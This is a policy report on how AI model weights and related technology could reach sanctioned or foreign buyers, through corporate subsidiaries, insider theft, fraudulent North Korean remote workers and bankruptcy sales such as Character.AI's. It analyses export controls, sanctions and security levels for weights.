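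The Atlantic Council sees the sales in Singapore as a repeat of what happened with spyware. In 2013 the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and related technology, agreed to control spyware too. Some countries never joined the arrangement and others enforced it loosely, so companies set up subsidiaries where the rules were weaker. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel. The Atlantic Council concludes that controls on named companies and countries will always lag behind changes in corporate structure.

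Chinese server makers have used similar tactics. The United States added Inspur's parent company to the Entity List in 2023, but Intel and IBM soon resumed business with its subsidiaries. One subsidiary moved its registered address about two kilometres away from the parent's. After the United States restricted another server maker, Sugon, in 2019, former executives started a company called Nettrix with Sugon's technology and customers. TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* recounts both cases. The United States did not add Nettrix and six Inspur subsidiaries to the list until 2025.

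The spyware seller QuaDream moved to escape its own government's rules, whereas OpenAI and Google remain in the United States and their customers set up companies abroad. The difference matters because the US government can regulate a few large American sellers much more easily than dozens of governments can regulate vendors that are able to leave.

The argument also applies better to hosted access than to chips. Apex's immediate parent and its ultimate parent, Alibaba Group Holding, are both Cayman Islands companies. A rule based on the place of registration would miss the connection with China, but since 2023 the chip rules have taken into account where the parent is headquartered. Alibaba got its computing power from Megaspeed because officials did not treat renting chips like buying them, and better information about who owned Apex would not have changed that.

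The council suggests expanding the suspended rule that extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have covered the Singapore customers just because their parents were on the 1260H list. The rule applies to companies owned by those on the Entity List, a list of military users and parts of the Treasury's blocking list, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). It also would not extend Apex's restrictions to Alibaba, because it passes restrictions from parent to subsidiary.

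The council also proposes tracking the executives of restricted companies when they move to new companies, which could have exposed Nettrix much sooner. Its proposal to check ownership through the whole chain of resellers is more relevant to distillation, since Anthropic traced earlier campaigns to resellers with thousands of accounts. But those resellers were already breaking Anthropic's rules, and many would probably lie about their customers too.

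## Insiders who sell or carry out secrets

Some of an AI developer's employees can already open the file containing a model's weights, while the operator of a foreign data centre would have to break into a protected server to copy it. Insiders have sold hacking tools to a Russian broker and copied Google's designs for AI supercomputers. Nobody has yet confirmed a case of an employee selling a model's weights.

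### The record on weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights by December 2025, and this still seems to be true a year later. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because a developer that does notice a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a buyer would want to hide the purchase.

The closest case since then was at OpenAI, which found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the device to one of its engineers, dismissed the engineer and called in the FBI. Prosecutors have charged the engineer with intercepting conversations, but the charge is unproven and their complaint does not explain what the recordings were for. OpenAI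 said it had no sign that the engineer had taken weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, the target was know-how shared in conversation.

Weights have leaked twice from people who had received early copies legitimately. In February 2023 Meta announced the first LLaMA models and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces to one another without a central server. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not stop the torrent. The makers of ChatBIT later fine-tuned one of these models, LLaMA-13B. They may have used a leaked copy or obtained one through an approved researcher, but the difference hardly mattered because anyone could find the file by then.

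In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, and other users noticed that its answers were much like those of models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. Miqu was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had built by further training Llama 2. Mensch did not demand its removal and only suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

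Neither leak seems to have involved payment or a sanctioned buyer. Both became known because the leakers made the files public. Someone who sold a copy to a single government would leave much less for outsiders to find, so the public record is more likely to include careless or idealistic leakers than paid ones.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the data centres where the company trains its AI models. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account, and continued for about a year. A jury later saw evidence that he had taken more than 2,000 pages. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems for using graphics chips, a custom networking part, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

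The files contained no model weights. Someone who had the files would know a good deal about how Google builds a computer for training large models, but would still need the chips, the training data and people able to turn the designs into a working system. But documents are much easier to remove than weights. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection.

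He seems to have been motivated by ambition and money. By about June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document he circulated that November, which mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, “we just need to replicate and upgrade it”. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

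Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Ding was in debt or that anyone had threatened him. American chip controls cannot explain why he started, because the first broad controls on AI chips for China came in October 2022, five months after his first upload. The controls may later have made his pitch more attractive, since a Chinese company restricted to weaker chips has more to gain from software that gets the most out of thousands of them.

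In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. It was the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August.

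Economic espionage requires that the thief know or intend that a foreign government will benefit, while a private beneficiary is enough for theft of trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was taking the files. In late 2023, months after the uploads, Ding applied to a state-backed talent programme and wrote of helping China match international computing infrastructure. Prosecutors could point to this application, but its timing makes it weak evidence of what he intended during the uploads.

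On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, but Chhabria thought this did not fully reflect a “systematic, brazen effort” to steal from Google. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

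On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law aimed at foreign people and companies that knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens American security or the economy. The penalties may include frozen assets and banking restrictions. The government can use the act without a jury verdict or proof that a foreign government benefited, so the failure of the espionage counts did not prevent the sanctions.

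The department's finding, as quoted by the Associated Press, covered theft on or after 5 January 2023. Ding uploaded files over a year, more than half of which fell before that date. He kept uploading for months afterwards, and in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he transferred the files to a personal computer.

The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan and says it received no warning. Ding did apply to MiraclePlus's start-up programme, but that does not show that the firm invested. Neither side's published remarks cite company records, which should show who owned shares in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus has backed some of China's most promising young companies, including the robot maker AgiBot.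 Investors in those companies now have to consider their connection with a sanctioned firm.

China's commerce ministry answered that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. A week after the sanctions, it published its own draft rules. According to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *Sanctions Update* (2026), the rules would let the ministry bar foreign companies from trading with or investing in China if they had infringed Chinese trade secrets in a way that endangered national interests. The ministry could act on a threat before any harm occurred. Both governments thus treat an employee's removal of technical documents as a matter of national security as well as commercial law.

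It is unclear how much Ding's files helped anyone. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, but there is no public evidence of how well it worked or how much of it came from Google.

### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, the part of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its closest allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight components for Trenchant's zero-day exploits and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Zero-day exploits are programs that break into devices through flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets.

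The Williams case is the nearest precedent for a paid insider passing a digital capability to a buyer in a heavily sanctioned country. Prosecutors said Williams sold the tools for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. He may have received much less, since the court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million in money, although he also had to give up cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* puts his employer's loss at $35 million.

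Prosecutors said he was enriching himself, and his purchases support that. The reports give no sign of debts or threats. He was a senior manager who had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, and he presumably earned a good salary. A company that looks for insider risk only among junior staff with money troubles would have missed him.

According to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026), Williams signed several written contracts that provided one payment for each sale and further payments for technical support. Someone who bought the weights of a closed model might want similar help, because such a model often depends on the developer's own software to run efficiently. An insider who kept the job could explain that software and supply the next version too.

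A judge in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026. According to iTnews' *Seven years' prison for Australian who sold zero-days to Russia*, she noted that he had admitted harming the intelligence communities of the United States and Australia. His sentence is more than seven times as long as Ding's. The tools Williams stole were weapons that would have worked immediately, whereas Ding took plans for expensive infrastructure that a buyer would still have had to build.

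The Treasury placed Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates under blocking sanctions the same day. The State Department also sanctioned Operation Zero, Zelenyuk and a related company under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had never used before. Both sets of sanctions came after the sales. Imposing them earlier would not have made the sales much more illegal, because stealing the tools was a crime whether or not the broker was sanctioned, but it might have made the money harder to collect.

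Operation Zero paid in cryptocurrency, and Zelenyuk had set up a company in the United Arab Emirates. According to The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026), that company dealt with customers in Asia and the Middle East and probably served to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. Chinese companies have similarly used subsidiaries in Singapore to obtain hosted access, although those sales were lawful.

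The Treasury also found that Operation Zero had resold Williams's tools to at least one unauthorised user. An insider who sells to one buyer cannot control who gets the next copy, and the same would be true of model weights. Weights would also be more durable in some respects, because an exploit stops working on updated devices once the manufacturer repairs the flaw, while a stolen model keeps working and loses value only as better ones appear.

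Exploits, however, have an established market. Operation Zero advertises prices of up to $20 million for tools that break into phones, so Williams had no trouble finding a buyer. There seems to be no comparable public price list for model weights, so an engineer who wanted to sell some would have to approach a foreign government or company directly, at considerable risk of reaching an undercover agent. Money would hardly be the buyer's main difficulty, since even $4 million would be a small fraction of what it costs to develop a leading model.

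### North Korean remote workers

Unlike Ding and Williams, who had real identities and long careers, North Korea's remote IT workers get work at companies under false names. Their government needs the money they earn because sanctions cut it off from most legal trade. On 31 July 2026, eleven countries issued a joint warning about them, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026).

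In this scheme, a worker, often living in China or Russia, steals an identity or pays to use someone else's, then builds a profile with an altered photograph and an invented career. The worker applies for remote jobs under this false identity and may send a stand-in to the interview. A company that hires the worker posts a laptop to an address in the United States or another acceptable country. An accomplice there keeps it switched on, often alongside dozens of others in what investigators call a laptop farm, and the worker operates it from abroad. The salary goes into someone else's bank account, and that person takes a fee and sends on the rest.

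Most of the money ends up with the North Korean state. Gerut (2025), in *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys*, cites a United Nations panel's finding that the highest earners may keep 30% of their pay and the lowest only 10%. Estimates of the total vary widely, and the panel put it at $250–600 million a year. The US Treasury's figure for 2024 is nearly $800 million, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. The FBI had estimated at most $1 billion over five years, which is hard to reconcile with $800 million in one of them. If each worker earned the expected $100,000 a year, the Treasury's figure would mean about 8,000 workers, which is within the range of 1,000 to 10,000 fake employees that one security specialist suggested to Gerut.

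Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm near Phoenix, helped North Korean IT workers get jobs at 311 companies and earn $17.1 million. Chapman received about $177,000 and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a network that used at least 80 stolen identities at more than 100 American companies. In October 2026, American authorities announced searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, in a scheme involving over 70 companies. The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026) reports these searches and the first case South Korea has disclosed at one of its own companies.

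Pressure is easier to see here than in the cases of Ding and Williams. Workers who earn too little face beatings, or a forced return home to possible imprisonment. Recruiters look for accomplices on forums for people recovering from gambling addiction. Evan Gordenker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Gerut that such people have debts and need the money badly, “and that creates leverage”. This is the best evidence among these cases that debt draws people into helping a sanctioned state, though these accomplices lend a name or a spare room and have no secrets to sell.

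For years North Korean IT workers mainly wanted their wages. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some, after being discovered by their employers, had begun to hold stolen code and data for ransom (Chukwu 2026, *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*). A joint advisory in September 2026 described a worker who extorted a company over payment and published its source code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m*. Gerut reports that the FBI believed growing publicity had made the workers more desperate. Exposure reduces what a worker can earn from a job, so stolen material is all they have left to sell.

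Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026) that a company that discovers such a worker may owe a penalty even if it did not know whom it was paying, because American sanctions impose strict liability. Paying the worker's final salary could be a further violation, and the worker may present a ransom demand as a claim for severance pay. Dismissal may not keep the worker out, because former workers reapply under new names, with a good knowledge of the company's systems and of what its recruiters want.

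No major AI developer has publicly said that it hired a North Korean worker. Most companies that have hired one stay silent to protect their reputations, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that it has not happened at an AI developer. AI companies hire many programmers, and Chukwu reports that the FBI found a North Korean doing remote contract work even for a US federal agency. The closest known case involves a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In 2025 prosecutors said that someone overseas had used one of the laptops in the 80-identity scheme to access the contractor's files, including export-controlled technical data, but they did not mention model weights.

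North Korean hackers can also reach an employer through staff who are looking for another job. One group pretends to recruit for AI and cryptocurrency companies, then asks applicants to run a coding exercise that contains malicious software. The September advisory reported at least 30,000 infected devices in more than 100 countries. The hackers mostly stole cryptocurrency, but some infections gave them a way into the applicants' current employers. An engineer at an AI company could unknowingly let them in this way.

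In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of the North Korean workers apparently could not write code, fix it or communicate professionally without Claude. Chukwu describes a driver's licence, submitted with a job application, that carried the hidden watermark of Google's Gemini. At least some of the workers therefore rely on hosted American models, although American sanctions forbid such services to North Korea. For now this hosted access is better documented than any North Korean attempt to obtain weights.

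### Why a job is not the same as the weights

A programmer usually needs to read and change source code, so a fraudulent employee gets some of it through the job. Very few employees need to copy the weights of a finished model. Most can test the model through the same kind of interface that customers use, while the weights stay on servers that only certain people and programs can read. A North Korean contractor hired to improve an AI company's website would probably not have permission to open the weights file.

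The size of the file is a separate obstacle. The time to move it is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 100 megabits a second the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

and at one megabit a second it takes a hundred times as long, or about 93 days. The table compares this with smaller and larger files. It assumes 100 kilobytes for each page of a document.

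| What the insider takes | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pages of documents | 0.2 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
| LLaMA-13B | 26 gigabytes | 35 minutes | 2.4 days |
| A model with a trillion one-byte weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 35 hours | 144 days |

Ding could have transferred a day's worth of copied material in a few minutes. Someone taking a trillion-weight model would have to sustain a large, unusual flow of data for most of a day, even on a good connection. A worker using a laptop farm would also have to send the data through the accomplice's home internet connection, where a terabyte takes over four and a half days to upload at 20 megabits a second. Many company laptops also lack the space to store a file that large.

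A developer can make this obstacle much larger by limiting how much data may leave the servers that hold the weights. A language model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. If a token is about four bytes of text, a connection of one megabit a second can carry about 2.7 billion tokens a day. A modest group of servers could therefore serve customers normally under a limit that would delay a thief by three months. The largest services need higher limits because they send far more text, and sending images or video would require higher limits still.

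The limit works only against someone who sends the weights over the network. An engineer with access to the right machine could copy the file to a terabyte drive that fits in a pocket and walk out with it. A thief could also compress the weights. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the file size and the transfer time, usually with a small loss of quality, and the leaked copy of Miqu was compressed. An administrator who is allowed to change the limit could also raise it, unless a second person has to approve the change.

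### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, defines five levels of security for model weights. Each level is based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Attacker's resources in RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days and $1,000 |
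| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

Level 3 is the first level meant to deal with insiders. RAND's advice for it includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and running a programme to detect disloyal or compromised staff. Level 5 would require measures that did not yet exist in 2024, and RAND expected developers to need government help to reach it.

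The Williams case suggests that level 3 may be too low for a well-paid insider. The $4 million that prosecutors mentioned is four times the budget in RAND's example for that level. A buyer that could offer an AI engineer that much would belong at level 4, even if it employed no hackers. A government can also threaten an employee's family, which costs very little, so the budgets are a poor measure of how much pressure an insider may face.

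*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, cites RAND's finding that AI laboratories' security was insufficient and that even heavy spending might not keep out the most capable states. Some laboratories have improved since. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced limits on outbound data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. But the security standard it was meeting did not cover sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to systems that handle the weights.

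As of February 2026, some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders (roughly level 3), while others had made no public commitments on security, according to the International AI Safety Report. Outsiders can rarely test whether the promised defences work, and developers have good reasons not to publish the details.

Level 5 is probably still out of reach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, describes protection against top-tier adversaries as one of the hardest problems in the field. It proposes special hardware to guard the weights, which could leave fewer ways to steal them even where the protected areas of today's chips are not secure enough. Such hardware might make a foreign data centre or a bribed administrator much less dangerous to a developer, but it would not protect plans like those Ding copied or a conversation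 in a conference room.

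## AI companies in bankruptcy: Character.AI

A developer that protects its weights from theft may still have to sell them to pay its debts. Character.AI, an American company whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Within two months it had agreed to sell its AI models, its app and most of its users' data to a company less than three weeks old. As of 5 December, the judge had not yet approved the sale.

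### From start-up to auction

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI, and investors once valued it at over $1 billion. In August 2024 Google hired both founders and many of their researchers, and licensed the company's technology. OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024) puts the fee at $2 billion, and PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026) puts it at $2.7 billion. Character.AI then faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm. When it filed for bankruptcy, it was losing $8–9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

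Disney had already agreed to offer jobs to most of the staff. It hired 66 of the 86, including the chief executive, and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. It also bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. The licence excludes the finished conversational models, training data and user data, according to Clubic's *Disney veut récupérer les équipes et la technologie de Character.ai*.

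A new Delaware company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, made the opening bid for everything else, offering to pay $10 million in cash and take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. It won the December auction with a bid worth over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash. Character.AI's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), lists the brand, website, mobile apps and AI models among the assets. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, but on 3 December the objecting states and a consumer data watchdog asked for a week's delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

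According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the signed contract filed in court also covers the AI models. That term almost certainly includes the weights, because the buyer plans to keep the service running and could hardly do so without them. Some of those weights may have come from other developers, because Character.AI said in August 2024 that it would make more use of outside models alongside its own.

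### The dispute over users' data

Almost nobody in the case has argued about the models. On 20 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale because it included private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In some chats, users had described self-harm or suicidal thoughts to characters posing as therapists. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that the states also complained that the contract does not require the buyer to keep existing privacy promises or honour requests to delete data.

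Character.AI answers that no under-18 accounts or associated data will transfer, and that adults' chats will transfer so that adults can keep using their accounts. The company does not mention its models in this exclusion. If it trained them on minors' chats, the buyer may still receive the resulting weights.

The states objected to a contract that named no parent company and allowed foreign investors whose identities only Character.AI would learn, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. This objection matters for the model weights as well as the chats. Character.AI also asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer confidential, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). Within days, a court filing identified the backer as an affiliate of Octave, an investment firm.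 The judge then said he would accept the opening bid, according to Russ's *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed* (2026). There is no public sign of a sanctioned or hostile investor, but the backer's name does not reveal whose money it manages.

### How a Section 363 sale works

Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company can keep operating while it deals with its debts. Its property becomes an "estate", which its managers usually continue to run for the benefit of creditors. Under Section 363, they can sell that property outside the ordinary course of business after notice and a hearing. The managers choose the winning bid. Creditors, state officials and the US Trustee (the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog) can object, and the judge approves or rejects the sale. Judges mostly consider whether the managers had a sound business reason, ran a fair process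 and found a buyer acting in good faith.

The estate must seek the most valuable offer, which courts often call the "highest and best" bid. In a 2025 case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, the winning bidder offered $7.1 million in cash and about $378,000 to pay overdue amounts on contracts, and agreed to take on certain other obligations. "Best" leaves some room to choose a more reliable buyer, but reliability here mainly means the ability to pay and complete the deal.

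A bankrupt company's estate includes practically every interest the company owns, tangible or not, so its model weights count as property of the estate. The law firm Lowenstein lists model weights among the assets that training and fine-tuning produce. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, but they can be trade secrets if the company has kept them secret. The buyer normally takes the property free of the seller's debts. For example, in the US Magnesium bankruptcy, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Order (A) Approving the Purchase Agreement* approved a sale free of all "liens, claims, encumbrances and interests".

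Ownership is harder to determine if the company built its model on someone else's. It may own its changes but have only a licence to the base model. A non-exclusive copyright or patent licence generally cannot pass to a buyer without the licensor's consent, according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*. Courts disagree about whether the bankrupt company may even keep such a licence. A LoRA file that modifies a closed model would be useless to a buyer who could not get the base model. If the base model is open-weight, the buyer can download it.

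### Creditors and care about the buyer

Suppose a bankrupt company owns a model that designs proteins, including some dangerous ones. A drug company offers $20 million and accepts limits on how it may use the model, while an unknown shell company offers $30 million and accepts no limits. Even managers who care a great deal about misuse would struggle to justify choosing the drug company, because creditors would receive $10 million less. The managers would need to show that the sale to the shell company was illegal or likely to fall through.

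The Character.AI contract shows how a buyer can resist conditions on a sale. According to Rijo, it requires a court order that imposes only obligations the buyer has accepted, and Character.AI's own promises about consent and age checks expire when the sale closes. The extra week that the states requested would also cost about $2 million, or 8% of the winning cash bid, at the rate of loss Character.AI reported when it filed. The actual cost is probably lower now that most of the staff have gone to Disney.

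Protecting data in a bankruptcy sale does not always reduce the price. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its co-founder Anne Wojcicki and a non-profit offered $305 million, nearly $50 million more than the rival bidder, and agreed to new limits on using the data, as Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reports. Wojcicki was an unusual buyer, though, because she wanted her old company back.

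Bankruptcy law also provides for an ombudsman to review sales of personal data, but for no similar official to assess what a buyer could do with a dangerous model. In October the US Trustee argued that the judge had to appoint a privacy ombudsman for the Character.AI sale (Geoghegan, 2026, *Watchdog Seeks Privacy Guardian In Character.AI Ch. 11 Sale*). The judge appointed one, but with the narrower remit that the company had proposed (Sullivan, 2026, *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*). The states have also invoked a federal rule that a bankrupt company must manage its property as state law requires (Athrappully, 2026, *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*). If a state restricted the transfer of dangerous models, the same argument might apply to weights.

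### Checks on a foreign or sanctioned buyer

Blocking sanctions depend on who the buyer is, so they apply even if the model is weak. A sale that needs the Treasury's permission still needs it after a bankruptcy judge approves the sale. The seller might still miss a hidden owner, and a blocked investor's 49% stake would not by itself make the buying company blocked, because the threshold is 50%.

Whether an export needs a US licence depends on both the item and the recipient. The United States has dropped its general control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Unpublished weights presumably still fall under the basic export rules as software or technology, so sending even an ordinary model to Z.ai would require a licence. Sending it to an unlisted private company in China usually would not, unless the seller knew of certain forbidden uses or the Commerce Department required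 a licence by letter, as it did for Fable 5 in June.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews deals that would give a foreign buyer control of an American business. It can also review some smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology or data. The president can block a deal or order the buyer to undo it later. The committee can review a deal however capable the company's AI is, and even if the company is bankrupt, but most deals are reported to it voluntarily. Its powers cover deals for businesses, so they might not apply if a buyer purchased only a weights file.

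The bankruptcy of A123 Systems, an American battery company, is a useful precedent. The Chinese car-parts maker Wanxiang won the auction for the company in December 2012. A123 sold its military business separately to an American firm, and CFIUS cleared Wanxiang's purchase the next month. An AI model would be harder to divide, because its dangerous and harmless skills are mixed in the same weights.

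The table shows how these rules would probably apply to a model below the level of any export control aimed at AI capability.

| Buyer | What could stop the sale |
|---|---|
| Sberbank | Blocking sanctions |
| Z.ai | The Entity List, if Z.ai would receive the weights |
| An unlisted Chinese company buying only the weights | Probably nothing, unless the Commerce Department demands a licence |
| An unlisted Chinese company buying the whole business | A CFIUS review |
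| An American fund with undisclosed foreign investors | Probably nothing, unless blocked persons own at least half or a foreign investor gains control |

Character.AI's user chats might be harder to sell abroad than its model weights. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk sales of Americans' sensitive personal data to buyers connected with China, Russia and several other countries.

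### Routes outside the auction

Struggling AI companies have more often transferred their technology through private licences than through bankruptcy sales. In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's employees and paid around $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June for about $330 million, according to OODA Loop. These deals didn't need a judge's approval and avoided the usual merger review. Microsoft and Amazon are American, but a foreign company could offer a struggling developer the same terms, and CFIUS might have no power over a licence alone.

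Customers could also keep weights after the developer fails. If a bankrupt company abandons a licence to its intellectual property, Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code generally lets the customer keep using what it licensed, provided it keeps paying. A customer with the weights on its own servers could therefore run the model after the developer's safety staff had left. This is an inference from the law, and there is no known case of it happening with a dangerous model.

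Unpaid staff have a motive to take something they can sell, as some insiders at solvent companies have done. No public case involves an AI company's weights. The closest parallel is Epic!, a bankrupt children's reading service, where people interfered with the company's intellectual property and payment systems. The court issued several injunctions, then imposed a judgment of over $2 million plus fines of $25,000 a day, according to Jenner & Block's *Jenner and Block and Novo Advisors Lead Epic Creations Trustee*. Most of Character.AI's staff had well-paid jobs at Disney, which removed much of the motive but left only about 20 people to look after the systems.

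After the Canadian computer retailer NCIX went bankrupt in 2017, some of its servers appeared for sale online with customers' records still on them. The same could happen to model weights on a failed AI company's own servers. Weights on rented servers are probably safer, because an unpaid cloud provider is more likely to delete them than to sell them.

A failing company might also publish its weights so that its work survives. After a bankruptcy filing, managers could hardly give the weights away, because that would destroy the value of a secret that belongs to the estate. Publication is more likely before the filing, or if someone pays for it. When the Dutch company behind the 3D graphics program Blender closed in 2002, users raised €100,000 to have the program's source code released. No AI developer seems to have published a leading model as it shut down, but weights that are already public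 can outlast their developer. The speech company Coqui shut down in early 2024, and people can still download its voice-cloning model, although nobody remains at the company to enforce the licence.

### How much dangerous capability is for sale

Character.AI's models are probably of little interest to a sanctioned state. The company built them for conversation and role play, and it lost its founders two years before the sale. The winning bidder offered $24.7 million in cash for the models, the brand and a service with about 12 million monthly users, far less than the cost of developing just a leading model. Disney expects to pay the former staff nine times the price of its technology licence, which also suggests that the models are worth relatively little on their own. *Character.AI Ch. 11 Tests New Model For Preserving AI Value* (Dick, 2026) argues that the value of an AI company can depend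 on unfinished technology and the employees who know how to develop it.

A buyer who wants a model with general ability can download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 instead of bidding for one. Large American companies have also tended to rescue struggling developers before their models reached an auction. They might be less willing to do so if many developers failed at once, and the bankruptcy of a leading laboratory would be far more serious than Character.AI's, but neither has happened yet.

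Small specialist companies are the more realistic worry. A model that designs proteins or finds software flaws may have no good open-weight substitute, even if its developer is tiny and the model falls well below any training-compute threshold. A buyer could acquire that capability for a few million dollars, and the bankruptcy court would have no routine reason to ask how dangerous it was.

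## The June 2026 export order and the law on published weights

In January 2025 the United States adopted a rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any buyer abroad. The Commerce Department gave up enforcing it before any company had to comply. In June 2026 the department went further and required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models. Both measures concerned models whose developers kept the weights private. American export controls do not cover published weights, and extending them to do so would be hard.

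### The 2025 control on weights

The rule added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled technologies. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold was more than a thousand times the roughly 8 × 10²² operations used to train LLaMA-13B, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. BIS thought no existing model met the criteria but expected some to do so soon.

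Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and officials would have refused by default outside a group of close allies. The control also covered large enough models trained abroad on American chips, so a developer that trained one in Malaysia would have needed a licence to export its weights from there.

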